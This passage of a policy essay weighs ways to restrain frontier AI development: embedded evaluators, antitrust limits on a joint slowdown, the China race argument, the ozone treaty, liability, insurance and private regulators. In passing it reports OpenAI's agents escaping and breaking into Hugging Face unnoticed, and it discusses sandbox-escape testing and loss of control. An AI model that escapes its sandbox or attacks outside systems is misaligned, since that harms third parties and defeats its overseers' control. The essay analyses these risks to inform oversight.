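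thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but finds that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. OpenAI describes the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and doesn't mention Altman's promise. The Accord asked for less, so OpenAI can meet it while falling short of what Altman offered.

Formal access is also of little use to outside evaluators if staff are afraid to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right,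 but if employees believe that talking to evaluators could get them dismissed, the evaluators' work would be harder even if that belief is mistaken.

Anthropic and OpenAI delivered something within three months, faster than any law could have. Much less is public about what the other four signatories have done. Amodei wrote at the end of November that Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators, and he now wants a law to require them.

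METR's access to both leading developers could matter most. If the two agreed on a limit, METR could tell each whether the other was keeping to it. This would be the quick inspection that makes caution worthwhile without a fine. But the developers have not agreed on a limit, and the evaluators' terms cover public reports, not warnings to a rival. A report that arrives after four months would also be too slow, since one developer is rarely more than a few months ahead of the other.

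### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, forbids competitors to agree on restraints of trade. The usual offence is fixing prices or restricting output. The Act is meant to stop companies from solving some of their collective action problems. Askell and colleagues note that a price war is a collective action problem for the companies, but their customers benefit from the low prices.

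An agreement to delay new models looks a lot like a cartel, since customers get fewer new products and old ones keep their value for longer. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction on output or innovation, and that an existing statute on cooperative research gives only partial protection.

Specialists disagree about how serious the danger is. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an American consumer group, who thinks the developers' own arguments have put them in a difficult position. Competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its motive. Bergmayer thinks the developers should have proposed joint safety protocols and presented slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust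 division, replies that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the end. He believes the law protects such an agreement as an ancillary restraint, a restriction that supports a legitimate joint purpose.

An agreement about safety can break the law if it limits how much companies do to improve it. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers would face less legal risk if they agreed on minimum precautions and left each company free to exceed them.

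In September Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because together these would protect them from challengers. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made much the same complaint, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

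Others say the companies don't need an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks without one. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The division's current head has offered to meet any developer with a concern.

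They are partly talking about different agreements. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this a useful model for sharing information about threats, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Ferguson's suspicion is most reasonable for agreements on pace, which Amodei's second step requires.

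Uncertainty about antitrust law can prevent even harmless cooperation. Just Security reports that companies' lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security because the law is too unclear. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic asking for guidance on what the law permits, so the problem predates the current argument about pacing.

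One remedy is the Justice Department's business review, in which companies describe a plan and the department says whether it would expect to challenge it. This suits shared tests or warnings about dangerous behaviour. A limit on pace would be safer in a statute, because companies can each obey a law without agreeing with one another. Trump's signature on the Accord would not give companies the same protection, since the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had tacitly approved of it.

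### Does restraint hand the lead to China?

A lawful agreement between American developers would still leave out Chinese developers. Many politicians and companies argue that if the United States slows down, a rival government will gain the most powerful AI and use it for espionage, propaganda and war. The argument is serious even for people who fear losing control of AI, because the rival may be no more careful. Amodei accepts much of it. He supports a slowdown only if the United States and its allies keep their lead. To protect that lead, he wants to restrict the sale of advanced chips to China and prevent Chinese developers from stealing models or training their own on those models' answers.

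The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, attacks a stronger version of the argument. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He says this is true only if a lead lasts, regulation slows developers significantly, and racing makes the country safer on balance, and he considers all three assumptions false.

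Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and asks why a country should give up permanent safeguards for such a brief advantage. This is good evidence that leads are short, but it also supports the opposing argument, because if a rival is only a few months behind, a pause of a few months is enough to lose the lead. The gap may also have widened since. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, wrote in September 2026 that two American companies dominated the frontier and that China was too far behind to threaten their position. If AI can speed up AI research, even a short lead could grow.

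His evidence on regulation and innovation is weaker. Much of the research concerns environmental rules, which have often affected competitiveness only slightly and have sometimes encouraged cleaner technology. The fall in new apps around the time of Europe's privacy law suggests that digital rules can do more harm. But frontier developers can afford compliance better than app makers, and requiring them to run monitors would slow them much less than banning training.

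His argument about security is the most persuasive. A country that abandons oversight makes its own models easier to steal and misuse, and it can't confine an escaped system to its rival's territory. So some safeguards are worth having even if China adopts none. The argument doesn't support a long pause by one country, because the danger from the rival's systems would remain.

Amodei's plan tries to avoid this problem by holding China back first, but that makes agreement harder. Alberto quotes China's *Global Times* newspaper, which describes the plan as an attempt to curb the country's AI through technological barriers and preserve American hegemony. A government that believes this has little reason to trust the offer and little to gain from a limit that would keep it in second place. By trying to reduce its own exposure, the United States therefore weakens two of the five conditions for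 cooperation, trust and shared gains.

### What have governments agreed so far?

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but the talks do not seem to have produced limits on either country's developers. After President Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. China's government calls it a dialogue on AI, while Trump's prefers the term "super intelligence". The next exchange was due by November.

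Amodei (2026) praises the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and it could be useful. If escaped agents attacked a Chinese hospital, a prompt call from Washington might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. But officials can only call about an incident they know about. OpenAI recognised the Hugging Face attack as its own agents' work only after it was over, so officials would not have known to use a hotline while it was happening.

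The EU wants a broader agreement. Uuk summarises a *Financial Times* report that Brussels is renewing its push for a global AI pact after November's American elections, hoping that a weaker Trump and voters' hostility to technology companies will help. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss the subject with the new Congress but expects it to take time. Officials are pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and campaigners have asked the EU to support it. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but can't bind them.

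Congress could make American law stricter, but the president conducts foreign policy, and Trump has called the fear that AI could cause human extinction a "hoax". A pact without the United States could still set rules for models sold in Europe, but it couldn't limit training in American data centres.

### How the ozone treaty got countries to join

Governments have restrained a profitable technology by agreement before. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty covers.

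At first, each country had a reason to stay out of the Montreal Protocol, because it would benefit from other countries' cuts and could sell CFCs to members' former customers. The treaty addressed this in several ways. It took effect only once countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so nobody had to cut alone. Members then stopped buying CFCs from outsiders, and later stopped selling to them. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

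Suppose treaty members refuse to trade with non-members, and a country gains 4 by staying out but would lose 10 if it could trade with nobody. It should join once members account for more than 40% of its trade. A payment of 2 for joining lowers that threshold to 20%. Each new member makes staying out less attractive for the others, so a treaty that attracts enough countries early can end up with nearly all of them.

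Substitutes made it affordable to phase out CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives in about five years if regulation created a market for them. People could still have refrigerators, and companies that developed alternatives could profit from the change. Frontier AI has no comparable substitute. Older models and narrow systems can do some of the same work, but a government that wants the most capable AI for its scientists or its army would have to go without it under an agreement that limited such systems. It would also worry that others could gain a military advantage by cheating, whereas secretly making CFCs offered no such advantage.

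Verification was easier too. A limited number of factories made CFCs, and the gases end up in the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and after the Chinese authorities cracked down, emissions fell again.

Inspectors can't detect an AI training run from traces in the air, but they could look for large data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and need chips that only a few companies can make. They would also have to distinguish chips training a new model from chips serving customers. As training methods improve, a developer will need fewer chips to cross the same limit. A thief who copies a finished model doesn't need a training run.

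Advanced chips could play the role that trade penalties played in the ozone treaty, since China wants them and the United States and its allies control much of the supply. But a trade penalty encourages a country to join only if joining ends the penalty. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and Amodei wants to keep those controls while seeking an agreement, so China would get no more chips by accepting limits. An offer closer to the ozone treaty's would let China buy more chips in return for accepting limits and inspectors. The United States would then have to be confident in the inspections before the first delivery, because it couldn't take the chips back if China later broke the agreement.

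## Can liability, insurance and private regulators do the job instead?

If AI were left mostly to markets, developers would build what they liked and pay for the damage they caused. They would buy insurance or hire private inspectors to keep that damage down. Part of the appeal is that this approach doesn't depend on rivals signing an agreement on limits, since a lawsuit needs only an injured person and a working court.

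### Permissionless innovation

In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), the policy analyst Adam Thierer says governments should treat new technology as "innocent until proven guilty", so that anyone may try an idea without asking permission. He argues that engineers learn how a product fails by building it, watching people use it and fixing the faults, and a rule that stops them from trying it prevents this learning. Such a rule may also miss the real danger, since officials can only forbid failures they have imagined.

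The losses from such a rule are hard to see because they are products that were never invented. Thierer regards these losses as the main harm of precaution, and the fall in new apps around the time of Europe's privacy law suggests that they can be large. He also cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, in which 68% of American federal regulations had never changed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because rules that still work don't need changing.

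In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) adds that most of the law AI needs already exists. When lifts were new, American legislatures wrote special rules for them. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating a lift that went faster than about two miles an hour, and Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson thinks that general duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care, last much better than special rules like these. For example, ChatGPT wrongly claimed that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. Libel law can deal with this because it has never required a human author. A company is liable if it publishes a damaging falsehood because it designed its product badly, or if it goes on publishing one after learning of the mistake.

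Both arguments draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who pointed out in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people and no central office could collect it. A hospital knows how its nurses use a diagnostic model, and a bank knows which mistakes its chatbot makes. A judge only has to understand the case in front of her, and later judges can refine her decision.

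This is a strong argument against making officials approve every use of AI. It is much weaker for frontier training, where the important knowledge is concentrated in a few companies and most of the people at risk don't have it.

Thierer accepts strict precautions as an exception, where harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and gives autonomous weapons as an example. But he wants critics to prove the danger by analyzing risks and benefits. His dispute with supporters of caution is therefore largely about whether frontier AI qualifies as an exception and who has to prove it.

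Lawsuits can keep products off the market too. In the 1980s, claims over the whooping cough vaccine drove several American manufacturers out of the business, and in 1986 Congress set up a no-fault compensation scheme to protect the supply.

### Shavell's four tests

The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account of when to rely on lawsuits in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well if a company knows more than a regulator about the danger and how to reduce it, because the company can then choose its own precautions. It also tends to cost less to administer, since courts get involved only after someone is hurt, while inspectors have to visit harmless companies too. Liability works badly if the company couldn't pay for all the harm, or if it would probably escape a lawsuit, perhaps because the victims don't know who hurt them or have each lost too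 little to sue.

The developer in the earlier worked example can earn 10 by skipping a safety test, at a 1% risk of doing 10,000 worth of damage. If a court would make it pay the full 10,000, its expected cost is 100, so it runs the test. But if everything the company owns is worth 800, that is the most it can lose, so its expected cost is only 8 and it skips the test. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A rich company would also skip the test if it had only a 5% chance of losing in court, since its expected cost would be 5.

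The tests give quite different answers for different harms.

| | A chatbot gives bad advice | Escaped agents break into another company | A catastrophe exceeds any firm's assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk better? | The companies that build and use the chatbot | The developer, if it looks | Nobody knows it well, but the developer has most of the evidence |
| Could the developer pay? | Almost always | Usually | No |
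| Would victims sue? | Often, unless the losses are small | Only if they can trace the attack | Perhaps, but too late to matter |
| Which costs less to run? | Liability | Liability, while such attacks are rare | Rules, since there are few developers to inspect |

Courts can already hold a company liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had said. Liability is less effective when a million people lose $5 each, unless a lawyer can combine their claims.

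The break-in is a harder case because of the third test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI's staff realised that their agents were responsible. A developer that kept worse logs or was less willing to admit responsibility might never have faced a claim. One remedy is to increase the damages. If victims can identify only one culprit in four, making that one pay four times the loss gives every developer the right incentive on average. Another is to require developers to keep reliable logs and report incidents, so that victims know whom to sue. This requirement is a light ex ante rule that makes liability work better.

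The developer's better knowledge of the risks would normally favour using liability to prevent a catastrophe. But a company that can't pay for the harm has too little reason to act on what it knows. Shavell concluded that societies should generally use both liability and regulation. A regulator can set a minimum standard for every company, including those that could never pay, and the threat of lawsuits can push companies with unusual risks to exceed it.

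### What victims can claim today

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving that anybody was careless. They still have to show that the system was defective and caused the harm, but a court can order the company to hand over evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume that the system was defective or that the defect caused the harm, and the company must then disprove it.

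The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim, so a company such as Hugging Face would get nothing. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue AI companies for carelessness, but in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Claims for carelessness therefore still depend on the national laws of 27 countries.

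The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, so judges mostly apply state law on negligence and defective products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue such claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide. The judge was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on either point. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

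American law is less helpful to a company in Hugging Face's position. Courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence when the two sides have no contract, and the cost of cleaning up after a break-in may count as purely financial. The main federal hacking law lets victims sue, but it requires intentional or knowing conduct, and nobody at OpenAI directed the agents to attack. A court might still find OpenAI liable, but a developer deciding how much to spend on barriers could reasonably doubt that a court would.

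Dickinson accepts that opaque systems strain existing law. He imagines a self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. The cause might be the code, the training data or an interaction between systems, and the victim may be unable to show which. Courts could leave her to bear the loss, as they do after accidents that were nobody's fault. Or they could impose strict liability, which means the company pays even if nobody can prove it was careless. Dickinson regards strict liability as a possible extension of old principles, but a developer might see it as a large new burden, so relying on the common law doesn't necessarily mean light obligations for developers.

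### Punitive damages for near misses

A court could not collect damages after a catastrophe that ruined the company responsible or killed the people entitled to sue. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes collecting some of the money beforehand. When an AI system does limited damage in a way that could have been catastrophic, Weil argues, the court should add punitive damages (payments beyond what the victim lost) for the larger risk.

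Suppose a set of tests carries a 1% chance of a break-in that does $10 million of damage, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million, but no developer could pay $10 trillion. A break-in is 1,000 times as likely, so a court could add one-thousandth of that sum, $10 billion, to the damages for each break-in. Before running the tests, the developer would then face an expected payment of $100 million for the catastrophic risk, which would give it a reason to spend money on reducing that risk.

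The idea is attractive because it lets developers choose their own precautions while giving them a reason to prevent harm they could never pay for. Weil also wants courts to treat the most dangerous AI work like blasting with explosives, where a company must pay for the harm it causes even if no one proves it was careless. He would require developers to carry insurance as well.

Weil's proposal faces serious legal obstacles. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil wants them to do so without either. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 1,000 times the compensation. If the limit were nine times, the court could add only $90 million, and the developer's expected payment would cover less than 1% of the catastrophic risk.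 In 2007 the Court also ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, and a catastrophe would mostly affect such people. A legislature could try a fine or a tax instead, but an agency would then have to calculate the amount.

Whoever calculates the damages has to estimate the chance of catastrophe. If one expert tells the jury it is 1 in 100,000 and another says 1 in a million, the right award is either $10 billion or $1 billion, and nobody has evidence to show which. The method also works only if a small accident happens first. A developer whose systems work well until they fail completely would pay nothing before the catastrophe.

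A critic might worry most about secrecy, since a $10 billion penalty gives a developer a strong reason to hide incidents that other people need to learn from. Weil's plan would need strict reporting duties, with heavier penalties for concealing an incident than for the incident itself.

### How insurers could police developers

A developer that can't pay for the harm it causes could be made to buy insurance. In the worked example, a policy covering the full 10,000 would cost about 100 if the developer skipped the safety test and almost nothing if it ran the test. The developer would therefore run the test, giving up 10 to save about 100. This works only if the insurer can check whether the test was run. Otherwise the developer pays the same premium either way and has even less reason to be careful, because the insurer bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard.

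In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' policing of their clients outweighs the moral hazard that insurance creates. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he states that it didn't fund the research. Insurers can charge careful clients less, make clients bear part of any loss, monitor them, and refuse cover to those who ignore a safety code. Some have also paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. Others have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information.

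Trout's first condition is that there must be a market failure for insurers to correct. If customers already punish a company for faulty products, insurance adds little. It can add much more where a rare disaster would harm outsiders and the company couldn't pay for the damage, or expects the government to rescue it. Trout finds several such problems in frontier AI, including a race for customers, overconfident founders, and the damage one company's disaster would do to the whole industry's reputation.

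The insurer must also be able to pay claims, and rare, correlated losses make that difficult. An insurer that covers 1,000 houses, each with a separate 1% chance of burning down this year, can expect about ten fires. The chance of more than 20 is below one in 500, so it doesn't need enough money to rebuild every house. Now suppose it covers 1,000 businesses whose agents all run on the same model, with a 1% chance each year that one flaw harms every business at once. The average is still ten claims a year, but in a bad year there are 1,000, and an insurer without enormous reserves would be judgment-proof too, meaning it couldn't pay what it owed.

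Insurers will struggle to set a price for catastrophic AI risk. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 74% chance of getting through 30 years without one. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, there is a 97% chance. After 30 years without a catastrophe, an insurer would still have little evidence about which of these risks it was covering, although the right premium for one is ten times the right premium for the other. The insurer with the most optimistic guess would offer the lowest price and win the business.

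Nuclear power is the closest precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, American operators must carry private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators must contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, so each has a financial interest in the others' safety. But the accident considered in Jarvis and colleagues' study of Germany would cost more than ten times that total, and the Act limits what operators owe. A federal agency also licenses and inspects every reactor. The precedent is good evidence that insurance can support approval regulation, but it hardly shows that insurance can replace it.

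Terrorism insurance needed government help as well. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to pay a large share of the biggest losses.

Trout's proposal takes account of these difficulties. He would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only, rather than require every AI company to hold a little insurance against everything. Ideally, they would do this through a single specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned and used. A single mutual wouldn't have to compete on price, and because the developers would own it together, each would lose money if another was careless.

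This is probably the best design for the purpose, but it gives up much of what makes markets attractive. Developers would have to buy cover they might not want from a monopoly, and Trout accepts that this is unlikely unless governments intervene. The owners would also be close rivals, who may not want one another's inspectors near their models. The mutual would make developers care about larger accidents than they do now, but not fully about the largest, because even with $200 billion it could pay only 2% of the damage from a $10 trillion catastrophe.

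### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments lack the skill to write good technical rules for AI, while companies have the skill but no democratic authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. They propose that governments set the goals and require developers to hire licensed private firms, which would work out how to meet them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, an AI developer that such a system would regulate.

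One proposal describes how private regulators might reduce the risk of AI helping people make biological weapons. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. An expert group decides which testers get a licence. It might begin with a general principle, such as high confidence that a model wouldn't help terrorists make certain toxins even if they used the best known methods to get around its safeguards. Each developer chooses and pays a licensed tester, and can later switch to another. The expert group keeps checking the testers' work, replaces the principle with more precise measures as it learns, and can suspend or revoke a licence.

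The testers are supposed to compete on price and efficiency. They can't openly compete on leniency, because all of them must meet the government's goal to keep their licences. Hadfield and Clark expect the prospect of profit to attract engineers and investors to develop better testing methods, which they think the public sector is badly placed to invent. Countries could also keep their own goals. Even if China and the United States never agreed on a standard, each could license the testers it trusted, and a developer could look for a tester that both accepted.

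The scheme works best where results are easy to count. In one example, a government sets a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars and checks whether each private regulator's clients stay below it. There is no such rate for permanent loss of control, because the only decisive result would come too late. The expert group would have to judge the testers' methods instead, so it would face much the same technical questions as an agency that approved the models itself.

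Hadfield and Clark acknowledge other weaknesses. Competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a type of AI, because each private regulator needs several clients and has to fear losing some of them. Frontier AI is close to that point. Private regulators may also help their clients cheat. The government has to pay for serious oversight and hire its own experts, and the scheme can't create the political will to do either.

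### What California enacted

California has taken up part of this idea in Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813. As first debated, the bill would have given developers civil immunity for harm from models that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim could show otherwise.

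The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification without forcing them to. But it would also have weakened lawsuits just as a private body was taking over from the regulator. If the certifier was lax, an injured person would have lost both protections. Legislators dropped the presumption.

They then considered a stronger public role. By the summer of 2026, the bill proposed a state commission that would publish two standards, one for complying with California law and another for going well beyond it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change but still opposed the bill, arguing that a California-specific scheme was premature. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Xinhua's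 *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September. SB 813 lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess AI risks. The agency must publish its criteria by May 2027. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may audit whether a company's controls satisfy state law. An auditor can't review its own work or have a financial interest likely to impair its objectivity. Accenture, which runs a joint business with Anthropic, might have trouble meeting that condition.

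Developers don't have to hire any of these organisations. If a developer does and is later sued, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The article says the phrase is unclear, but that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That benefit is much smaller than immunity and fairer to victims, but it may not persuade many developers to pay for a thorough audit.

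SB 813 is therefore only part of a regulatory market. It has licensed private assessors, but it neither requires developers to use them nor sets the safety outcome they must achieve. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that another law Newsom signed in September, SB 1119, requires companies that run companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits. For now, California has no such audit requirement for models that could help cause a catastrophe.

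### The rating agencies

Finance shows what can happen when companies choose and pay the firms that assess their products. Before 2008, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. Regulators relied on the ratings when deciding what banks and other investors could safely hold, which gave the ratings something like the force of law. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. It eventually downgraded 83% of them, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report.

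Hadfield and Clark blame the credit rating agencies' failures on a lack of oversight. The law shielded the agencies from liability for their mistakes, and no government body formally checked their work. Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government would audit private regulators and withdraw the licences of bad ones. This is a fair reply, but the bad ratings became apparent only years later, when borrowers stopped paying their mortgages. A lenient tester of AI systems could also look as good as a strict one for years.

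Competition didn't solve the problem either. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from the two leaders, the leaders' ratings rose and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. Banks with doubtful mortgages to sell didn't want accurate ratings, and competition between private evaluators improves their work only if their customers want accuracy.

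An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better remedy. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported figures just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed the system for some of 473 factories over two years, as they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories they audited began to pollute less.

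The factories still had private auditors, but no longer chose them, and someone else checked the auditors' work. Governments could set up AI audits the same way for tests that a second team can repeat, such as whether an agent gets out of its sandbox.

### Who sets the target, and who checks it?

Each of these arrangements leaves some work to private parties and some to the state.

| | Who decides what is safe enough? | Who checks? | What must the state do? |
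|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | Judges and juries, after the harm | The victim's lawyers and experts | Run courts and enforce their judgments |
| Weil's punitive damages | Judges and juries, after a near miss | The victim's lawyers and experts | Change the law on damages |
| Trout's insurance | The insurer | The insurer | Make developers buy cover |
| Regulatory markets | The government | Licensed private regulators | License them, audit them and make developers hire them |
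| SB 813 | Existing state law and, for frontier risks, largely the developer's own framework | An assessor the developer may choose to hire | Designate qualified assessors |

For ordinary harms, the case for relying on markets is persuasive, and the state can limit itself to little more than keeping the courts open. For catastrophic harms, the schemes that seem most likely to work all rely on compulsion. Supporters of regulatory markets and supporters of approval by a public agency may both want the government to set the standard and outsiders to test the model. They disagree about whether those outsiders should be officials or contractors, but it matters more whether the developer can replace them when it dislikes their findings.

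The case for private regulators is also weaker at the frontier than elsewhere. Hadfield and Clark expect a government to find it easier to oversee five or ten private regulators than 1,000 AI companies. But only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so private regulators would hardly reduce the number of organisations to watch. They could still attract engineers, because a private firm can pay them more than a government usually can, but the government would need enough engineers of its own to recognise a bad test.
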